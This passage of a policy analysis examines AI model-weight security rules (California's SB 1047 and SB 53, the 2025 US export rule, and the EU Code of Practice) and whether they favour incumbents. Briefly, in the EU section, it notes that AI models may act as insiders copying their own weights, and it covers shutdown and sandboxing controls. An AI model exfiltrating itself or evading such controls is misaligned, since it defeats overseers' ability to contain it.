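The bill required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before training a covered model. The protections had to suit the risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning adversaries with great expertise and resources. The bill named no security level, but on RAND's scale such attackers begin at about SL3. The first draft listed theft and accidental release of the weights among the harms to prevent. The final text listed theft of the weights among the incidents that developers had to report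 to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's safety and security plan with those of other companies with comparably powerful models. This gave the leading labs some influence over the standard without lobbying. If they spent heavily on protection, a newcomer with a similar model and a less extensive programme would have looked careless by comparison.

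The duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so a company could have guarded a model during training and then published its weights. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng objected that leading researchers disagree about how to protect a model and what protection would be "appropriate", so developers could not know how to comply. That is a fair complaint about a vague standard, and the vagueness would burden companies with few lawyers most. But Ng quoted the clause with an ellipsis in place of "controlled by the developer", which makes it look as if a publisher of weights had to police every downloaded copy.

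### Switching off a downloaded model

The shutdown clause was a bigger threat to open weights. A developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In February, this meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody of "a person", which could be anyone. No company could shut down every downloaded copy of a model it had published. The first draft lifted the requirement only for models whose developers could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability, so openly releasing any other model would have been close to impossible.

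A later draft limited the shutdown to machines held by the original developer or by a computing-cluster operator. It was also meant to exempt openly licensed copies, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording needlessly hard to interpret. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition again, as its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains. The shutdown would now apply to covered models, their training, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called it "crystal clear" that the requirement ended once a model had left the developer's possession.

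In a16z's letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's chief legal officer pointed out that "controlled by a developer" qualified only the derivatives of covered models. Read literally, the clause still reached every covered model, wherever it was. Wiener had a decent answer, because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would have been a derivative outside the developer's control. But a company deciding whether to publish a $100 million model would rather not rely on that reading. By the final vote at the end of August, legislators had added "controlled by a developer" to the item on covered models as well.

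The best-known attack on the clause appeared four days after a16z's letter, in a Fortune opinion piece by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024). Li wrote that developers would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might delete, and that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Her criticism fit the February bill fairly well. But the committee had written its June definition so that developers could put the switch in their hardware without changing the model, and the final wording resolved the issue.

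### Answering for other people's changes

After the shutdown clause was fixed, a harder problem remained because the developer's other duties were not limited to copies it controlled. It had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from a model acting with little human oversight.

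The committee's figures show how little fine-tuning it takes to alter a model. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while a customer could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000, one 65-millionth of that number. Yet the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing used to make the model. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a range, writing that "It is not clear that this is possible". Their remedy was to let regulators change the threshold from 2027.

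The final bill's definition of a derivative was also unclear. It covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which, taken literally, would have left out the cheap modifications people were worried about. A court would have had to decide whether this was a drafting error.

Lee concluded that the only safe course for Meta might be to keep its largest models closed. He argued that a truck can be turned into a bomb, but a law requiring truck makers to certify that theirs couldn't be would amount to a ban on trucks. He also doubted whether a court would let a developer weigh a model's benefits, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, against its harms. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, disagreed, telling Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

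Mowshowitz's answer works for a model that would help someone kill thousands of people, but for many models nobody is sure. The bill made no distinction between open-weight and closed models, but its standard of care would have been much more demanding for open weights, because their publisher has to be right on the day of release. Brooks (2024), writing for Stability AI, a company that publishes models, warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that a bill aimed at Big Tech could unintentionally suppress open releases. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the aims of responsible development but wanted changes to protect open source.

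Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whatever the model's size, whereas only the attorney general could sue under his bill. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Li that developers would only have to take reasonable precautions against a short list of catastrophes, not predict every use. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American courts.

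Ball was not persuaded. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he feared that juries would in practice hold frontier developers, especially those that published open models, liable for any catastrophe. His second objection is a concrete example of the political part of the spillover claim. Each developer had to send the attorney general a yearly assessment of how its safeguards might fail. Ball wrote that this would force open-weight developers to admit in writing that their models were less secure than closed ones, and that the admission "can and will be used against them".

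### Start-ups, lawyers and the board

Li expected the bill to harm universities and "little tech" as well as open source. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but she wanted public investment to lift them above it, and the rules would then apply to them. Wiener answered that a developer spending $100 million on one model is not a start-up in any ordinary sense, and that the large labs had already promised the White House they would do the testing.

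According to a16z, many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train their models, but they had not necessarily spent that much on a single training run. Li's company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, Fortune (2024) reported, and would have had to spend more than 40% of it on computing for one model to be covered. According to a16z, Llama 3.1, Gemini Ultra and probably GPT-4 already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But their developers had used that much computing to train them from scratch, not to fine-tune a covered model, so none met the definition.

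The a16z argument about legal costs was better. That summer's draft required a company officer to certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury. a16z wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" for this, while a start-up has to hire expensive outside counsel. This applies the fixed-cost argument to paperwork. The final bill dropped the perjury penalty but kept the yearly statement and a yearly outside audit.

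The Chamber of Progress, a trade association with large technology companies among its backers, told the Assembly that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players". It complained that the bill treated models derived from existing ones more leniently than models built from scratch, which would favour companies that already had a model to build on. The committee closed one such gap, which would have let a developer escape the rules by copying its own model onto other machines. Its staff denied that the bill would "create exorbitant costs for startups". The association's campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, claimed that large companies favoured derivative models and start-ups built new ones, but under a $100 million threshold the reverse was mostly true.

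Ng was more worried about the regulator. The June draft created a Frontier Model Division under a five-member board, with power to charge fees and adjust the thresholds, and he predicted that the board would be "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture". Open-source contributors, who have no revenue to pay lobbyists, would then lose out. The final bill dropped the division, gave the board nine members including one from the open-source community, and barred anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company. The board would still have had to approve the yearly changes to the thresholds, which would have given companies a reason to lobby it.

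Two provisions of SB 1047 supported competition. One was a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, though it depended on funding that the legislature had yet to provide. The other, in the June draft, required developers of covered models and operators of large clusters to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate among customers. The final bill dropped this requirement, a change that would have suited a company that wanted the bill to protect it from competitors.

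### Most of the incumbents were against it

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes where the main parties stood after the bill passed. The table combines that account with the committee's June list and the parties' own letters.

| Party | Position | Interest or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Catastrophic risk; access for academics and start-ups |
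| Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI researchers | For | Catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic | Measured support, after amendments | Covered by the bill; expected serious misuse within one to three years |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | For | His company would probably have been covered |
| OpenAI | Against | Covered; called national security a federal matter |
| Google | Against | Covered; wanted rules on harmful uses, not on development |
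| Meta | Against | Covered; largest American publisher of open weights |
| a16z | Against | Investor in nearly 100 AI companies, some of them open-source developers |
| Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator | Against | Start-ups |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Against | Trade associations |
| Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Dean Ball | Against | Open source and innovation; Li had a start-up |
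| Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, members of Congress | Against | Lofgren called the science of AI safety underdeveloped |

One group quoted by the Chamber of Progress called SB 1047 "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". But Google, Meta and OpenAI, which were best placed to know what compliance would cost them, all opposed the bill. Their opposition is good evidence against the influence claim as applied to SB 1047. The a16z letter is awkward on this point, since it cites concern from "nearly every major developer and investor" and later warns that the bill would work "to the benefit of big tech".

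The inference has limits. Companies can oppose a rule because they hope for a more convenient one elsewhere, and OpenAI said it wanted the federal government to act instead. Meta's opposition is what one would expect if the bill favoured closed models, so it fits the spillover claim quite well. Lobbying also doesn't show how much the rule would have cost a newcomer, which depends on its thresholds and duties.

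Anthropic is the only covered company that visibly shaped the text. It wrote to Wiener in July, he adopted many of its proposals, and it then gave the bill measured support. Ball, who wanted SB 1047 defeated, found the letter sensible and complained that the final bill had not followed it closely enough. Critics of the bill should have disliked the proposals if they had been meant to burden smaller competitors. As Ball read the letter, Anthropic wanted a developer's liability to depend largely on the quality of its safety plan, which would have made the law more predictable. That would have suited a company already known for its safety plan, but it would also have helped other covered developers.

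Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared the other kind of capture, in which industry prevents a rule that the public needs. The defeat of SB 1047 also fits this kind of capture if the public needed the bill. Bengio (2024) thought the legislation was "direly needed", while Ball thought a rule like it would be justified only once there was evidence of dangers that he did not yet see.

### The veto

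Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called it too broad and asked for rules aimed at AI in high-risk settings, to be worked out with experts including Li. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Ng quoted that line with approval in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

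The governor objected that the rules covered only large developers, whereas critics had complained that they would also reach small ones. A law that followed his reasoning could have placed duties, perhaps lighter ones, on many more start-ups than SB 1047 would have. Ng's list of the people who had defeated the bill included Martin Casado and Marc Andreessen of a16z, Garry Tan of Y Combinator, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun of Meta. Most of them had investments or careers in open models or start-ups.

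### SB 53 asks for disclosure

In June 2025, the expert group that Li helped lead recommended more transparency from frontier developers. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that recommendation, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
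| Security | Reasonable protection, judged in court | Publish and follow one's own practices for securing unreleased weights |
| Shutdown | Capability required for models under the developer's control | Not required |
| Harm from modified copies | Reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations; damages on top | $1 million per violation |

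In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million a year "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raised it to $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Frontier developers below the threshold must still report serious incidents and publish some information when they release a model, but they don't have to publish a safety framework.

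SB 53's security clause covers only unreleased weights. A developer has to describe how it prevents staff or outsiders from altering or taking them without authorization, and the obligation ends when it publishes the weights. The clause does not make open release harder, so the claim that security rules also burden open models is weaker against it than against any draft of SB 1047.

It also demands much less than SB 1047 would have. A company may choose a low level of security, as long as it describes that level truthfully and keeps to it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company on the upper tier, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train, and $100 million for one that cost $1 billion. Because the upper tier is defined by revenue, a lab that has raised several billion dollars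 but sells almost nothing could hold a model worth stealing and not have to tell the public how it protects the weights. California accepted that risk to spare newcomers, which is the opposite of what the capture theory predicts.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company already published a framework like the one the law requires, so compliance would add little cost, while any competitor that had disclosed less would have to catch up. But the competitors in the upper tier were mostly richer than Anthropic. OpenAI told Newsom that labs should have to comply only with federal standards, and a16z suggested that some state AI bills were unconstitutional, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. The $500 million threshold reappeared in federal proposals in 2026, including Anthropic's own.

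New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form close to SB 1047, with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. They added the $500 million threshold and reduced the fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed its own law on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), ranked the California, New York and Illinois laws as the strongest in the country.

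### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that described AI as a real and mysterious creature and defended being afraid of it. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and a venture investor, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He wrote that the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

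Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a public statement. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard.

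Sacks had the weaker case on whether Anthropic was responsible for state legislation. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, Wiener had published an outline of it in September 2023, and Anthropic gave its measured support only in the last weeks before the vote. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, and a leading lab's endorsement helps a bill pass, but that doesn't make the company the main cause. The exemption is a strong reply on direct costs, at least for SB 53, the one law Anthropic had endorsed. Sacks could have said more about the burden of following different rules in many states, which one state's exemption can't remove.

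Amodei's argument about customers is less convincing than it looks, because the critics' charge concerns Anthropic's competitors. A start-up that builds an app on Anthropic's Claude models is a customer, but one that trains its own frontier model, or helps other companies run an open-weight one, could take business from Anthropic. The customers could prosper even if the charge were true. Judging by SB 53, the charge still fails, whatever Anthropic's interests may be, because the law's thresholds leave small frontier developers with few requirements and companies that only run someone else's open model with none.

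a16z has since made the same accusation in general terms, using Yandle's story. Advocacy groups combine idealists who want to protect the public with opportunists who "know they're protecting market share", it wrote, and its own political programme exists to defend new companies. The firm's investments give it as direct a stake in the outcome as Anthropic has.

### Costs since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and there is still very little evidence of its cost. No developer appears to have published its compliance costs, and no company is known to have given up training frontier models because of the law. This is weak evidence that costs are low, since founders who decide against starting a company seldom announce it. Most of the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required them, so their extra expense is probably for legal review,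 incident reporting and keeping the documents up to date.

SB 53 had been in force for seven months when Meta resumed publishing some models in August 2026, so the law evidently did not stop it. But the release of Muse Glimmer, a small model, is weak evidence of whether a company would publish one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

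## The 2025 US export rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that made strong security a condition of some AI business abroad. Two days later, an industry newsletter called it regulatory capture. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows what it would have cost them. But its terms show how officials who were very worried about stolen weights treated open models, and which companies stood to gain.

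The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and about twenty other places, nearly all under American arms embargoes, could buy almost none. The remaining 150 or so countries, including Israel, India and Yemen, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Small orders and purchases by approved companies did not count toward this limit.

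### Closed weights and published weights

The rule also introduced the first export controls on AI models, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A developer would need a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally approve applications for recipients from the allied group and refuse the others. Companies from the allied group could also store the weights without a licence anywhere outside the embargoed countries, provided the building met the rule's security standards. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips under US export controls.

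The rule placed a light burden on American laboratories. They could keep their weights in the United States, their permanent foreign staff could work on them without a licence, and customers abroad could continue using the models over the internet. No existing model had reached the threshold, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025).

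The rule exempted open-weight models, however much computing was used to train them. American export law does not cover technology that its owner has published, and the rule's security guidelines ended with a promise not to "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company that fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private stayed exempt unless the further computing exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing used to train the best open model, whichever was greater.

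In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS said the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, even those above the threshold. The legal wording differed slightly because it compared computing rather than performance. It exempted a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model.

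If the best open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. But if an efficient developer had trained the best open model with only 5 × 10^25, the same closed model would have stayed under export control, even if it did worse than the open model on every benchmark. Developers could ask BIS for a ruling, which might have settled the question in practice. Europe's code of practice also has an exemption tied to the best open model.

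BIS based the exemption on the reasoning that a thief gains little from a closed model when a better one is free to download. It concluded that it could stop controlling a closed model once open ones had caught up, though the same reasoning could also be used to argue that governments must stop people from publishing strong models.

### What approved data-centre operators had to do

A company from the allied group could apply once to become a "universal validated end user". With that status it could build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group without a separate licence for each shipment of chips. Companies from either the allied or the middle group could apply for a "national" status, which covered one country at a time and had a cap that would rise to about 320,000 H100s by 2027.

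Both kinds of operator had to meet FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own agencies, and High is its baseline for the most sensitive unclassified data. Until then, a company had to meet that baseline only to sell to the government. The table lists the rule's main conditions, taken from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

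| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| General security | FedRAMP High standards and nine further controls, with a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor |
| Buildings | No windows in the main server areas; constant patrols, or intrusion detectors with a 15-minute response |
| Weights above the threshold | Storage on machines that no other organisation uses; monitored limits on how fast data can leave |
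| Staff | No unescorted access for people who had worked for an embargoed country's government, army or spies; an insider-threat programme |
| Ownership and suppliers | No control by embargoed countries and no dependence on their advanced chips or networking equipment |
| Chips | A full count twice a year; protection against tampering; notice before moving them between countries |
| Training | No training of controlled models outside the allied group, or for companies from outside it, without permission |

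Some of the rule's security requirements closely resemble RAND's plan. If an intruder could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to narrow that connection to a well-defined interface. In the earlier example of a two-terabyte model, this requirement would have covered the connection carrying a terabyte a day but not the one limited to 10 gigabytes a day, since extraction would have taken 200 days, just over six months. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the standards for buildings, weights and staff.

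The rule also limited where a universal operator could put its computing power. At least 75% had to stay in the allied group, which left up to 25% for middle-group countries, with no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits were meant to keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries. They don't prevent the theft of model weights, so a government could drop them and still require the security measures.

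### The government's reasons

The official notice, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), argued that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It cited assessments by the national intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security. It also expressed concern that Chinese organisations were getting round the existing chip controls by renting computers in third countries or building data centres there through shell companies.

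The Carnegie Endowment traces the rule's design to a deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and became a partner of Microsoft in exchange for Nvidia chips. Officials thought this had worked but was too slow to repeat country by country. They wanted a standard procedure in which American cloud companies, and some trusted local ones, would control access to the chips.

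That is a real security rationale, and it also explains much of the trouble that followed. Only a large company can monitor thousands of machines in many countries, and acting as gatekeeper brings that company customers.

### Capture by three cloud companies

The newsletter SemiAnalysis, from a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, published *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. In it, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote that the rule "was effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They expected the American giants to win universal status easily and then ship chips to the middle group with little trouble, while local providers struggled with caps. According to their data, the big American cloud companies already kept enough of their computing at home and in allied countries to meet the 50% and 75% limits for years.

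CSIS explained how local companies might lose business to American ones. A data centre developer in Malaysia usually borrows heavily and needs tenants quickly. If approval for national status took too long, loan payments would fall due while the building stood empty, so the owner would probably lease it to an American company that already had permission.

The 7% limit also favoured large companies. To put 20,000 chips in Malaysia under universal status, a company would have had to own about 286,000 altogether. A start-up that wanted to serve only South-East Asia could not have used the status. It could have sought national status instead, which had no such percentage limits and allowed about 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025. But it would have had to give BIS a list of its customers and meet the same security standards as Microsoft, with far fewer chips to spread the cost over.

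So the rule did favour large American cloud companies, but that doesn't show they had captured it. Patel and colleagues themselves reported that Microsoft's plans in Malaysia would take it up to the 7% limit and that Oracle was far over the limits. They also expected most of the largest newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, to be unaffected. They called the rule "unabashedly nationalistic", and nationalism explains much of what they found better than capture does, since a government can favour its own country's companies without prompting. Microsoft's part in the G42 deal is suggestive, but it falls well short of showing that the three companies shaped the text.

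Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted regulatory capture at a later stage. Approved companies would work closely with their regulators, then press them to interpret and update the rules in ways that protected the companies' position. New firms would struggle to enter the market, and a chip shortage would raise prices for everyone else. The prediction of capture is plausible because BIS had so much discretion. It could revoke an operator's status or add conditions when the operator entered a new country, so every operator would have had a reason to keep lobbying.

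The most direct barrier to entry applied to AI developers outside the allied group. An Indian or Singaporean company needed permission from BIS to rent computers from an approved operator and train a closed model above the threshold, however well it planned to guard the weights. CSIS describes the aim as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The restriction protected American laboratories from some possible competitors. It also protected France's Mistral, because France was in the allied group.

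Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser under Trump, praised the rule's approach in a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic stood to gain from weaker foreign competition, but the rule would also have controlled the weights of its own future models. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which does not compete in the AI market, also urged the administration to go ahead with the rule.

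### Oracle's objections

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hardest against the rule. Oracle, an American software company with a large cloud business, published several furious blog posts by Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) objected that FedRAMP High exists to protect government data. He wrote that thousands of commercial data centres had been built without it because their customers never needed it, and that adding it would "fundamentally change the economics" of building them. Oracle had been through the process itself, and Glueck called it "not for the faint of heart", though he did not say how much it cost.

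Glueck also thought the requirement was far too broad. It applied to an operator's data centres, including those in allied countries, whether or not they held controlled weights. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) pointed out that chips running a health service or checking a bank for money laundering do not threaten anyone. He wanted the government to find out who was using the very large clusters that can train frontier models, and to regulate those. This is a good objection to applying the weight-protection standards so widely, but a weaker one to guarding the chips, because smugglers can resell them whatever they were running. Glueck replied that a cloud provider always knows where its chips are.

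His strongest claim was that no data centre outside the United States could comply, because FedRAMP High includes a control that keeps systems on American territory. On that reading, the rule would have let companies build abroad only if they met a condition that no foreign site could meet. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, and the rule required security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, which left some room for a more sensible reading. But a company about to spend billions on a foreign site would want BIS to confirm that reading in writing.

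Oracle was a major cloud company, and Glueck listed it with Google, Amazon and Microsoft among those that could apply for universal status. According to CSIS, its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit, which gave it a strong reason to oppose the rule whatever the effect on security. Glueck also wrote that the rule's supporters claimed to be shielding American cloud companies from global competition, and replied that the companies didn't want this protection ("we don't need a ride").

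He was probably still right that the cost would have hurt smaller companies most. CSIS thought large providers in the allied group would find many of the requirements routine because they already had compliance staff and monitoring systems, while companies from the middle group would have less of this in place. But without figures, it is impossible to say whether the security standards alone would have kept anyone out.

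### A reason to publish

The rule is strong evidence against the political part of the spillover claim, the fear that governments that protect closed weights will later restrict open ones. The same officials who wanted server rooms without windows let anyone publish a model of any size. The control on weights applied only to closed models, and that would have given some developers a new reason to release theirs.

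If a company in the United Arab Emirates trains a model above the threshold on American chips, American export law applies to the weights everywhere, even if they never enter the United States, unless the company publishes them. CSIS called this exemption an "escape hatch" and worried that it would push middle-group countries towards open models, where China was becoming the leading contributor.

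CSIS also explained why the exception for published weights might not help these developers. Few of their countries had enough computing power to train such a model at home, so they would have to rent it. A cloud provider could not know before training began that the customer would publish the result, and might refuse the job. BIS had made refusal more likely by warning providers that this kind of work carried a "substantial risk" of an illegal export.

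American laboratories had much less reason to publish. A company that sells access to its model would be giving away its main product to avoid a storage rule it could probably meet. Patel and colleagues thought the top three laboratories already had good enough security to get their licences without much difficulty. The government also gave up little by granting the exemption in January 2025, because no open model had reached the threshold. Nobody found out whether officials would have kept the exemption if someone had published a model that officials considered dangerous.

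### What survived the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to a note on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS also promised a replacement. The security standards were not due until January 2026, so no company had to meet FedRAMP High under the rule.

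The US government reimposed controls on models in June 2026, in a much harsher form. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for all its customers to ensure it complied, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

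The 2025 rule had not restricted foreign staff or online customers. Lawyers doubted that the department could go further because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order lasted less than three weeks, but it cut off the best products of a leading closed developer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such companies controlled the policy.

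That August, the White House again exempted open models, this time by drawing up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release that covered only closed ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders could not check how it justified the exemption.

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, only on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the parts BIS kept, mainly an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. To address the old worry about remote access, the new rule also requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing to companies from China or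 other embargoed countries.

The November rule also restores the preference for American companies. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can now expand in Malaysia without the 7% limit that Oracle had feared there, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips. This advantage depends on where a company has its headquarters and would exist even if nobody had proposed a security standard for model weights.

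## The security commitment in the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Union adopted a voluntary code, now in use, for developers of the most capable models. Its security duty applies only to models at least as capable as the best open one. The American export rule had a similar limit. It would have stopped controlling closed models once a better one was free to download, but it never took effect.

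### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024. Article 53 sets duties for providers of all general-purpose models, mainly on documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties, including adequate cybersecurity, for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier of capability. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. That much computing cost only about $10 million at 2024 prices. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded the EU threshold.

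CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that a code of practice under Article 56 turns these duties into working rules. The Commission's AI Office picked independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome to chair the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, led the group on technical safeguards.

Developers who decline to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance by other methods. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories have a taskforce, chaired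 by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. This gives them a regular channel to the regulator that other companies lack.

### Ten hackers and a million euros

Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the security duty. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", a list of the attackers its defences should stop. The list must include outside groups not working for a state. The glossary defines such a group as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target when they start.

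The list must also include insiders, from disgruntled employees to industrial spies, so the minimum is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. The Code also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. It doesn't explicitly mention states. A developer must add "other expected threat actors" based on what its models can do now and will soon be able to do, so the developer judges when a foreign intelligence agency belongs on the list.

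An appendix sets out the measures. A developer keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and decrypts them only into temporary memory. It limits how fast data can leave through software that has access to the weights, reviews who has access at least every six months, and runs background checks on those people. It uses confidential computing "as appropriate", and runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop them from copying themselves elsewhere. Much of this resembles RAND's urgent recommendations from 2024. The final text requires no particular security level. It mentions RAND once, as an example of guidance that a developer can compare its defences against in its report to the AI Office.

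The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 commitments. The third draft had 18, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and the final version has 12. Some developers' representatives had wanted looser security rules. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the second draft's rules for stored weights "overly prescriptive" and asked for measures based on risk and outcomes, with the detail left to technical standards.

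The paper asked for fewer fixed requirements, and the final text goes a good way towards that. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the choice. A request for flexibility is poor evidence for the influence claim in its usual form. Flexibility has a drawback for small developers, though. A company with a large security team can design an alternative and defend it to a regulator, while a start-up might prefer a checklist.

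### When the duty ends

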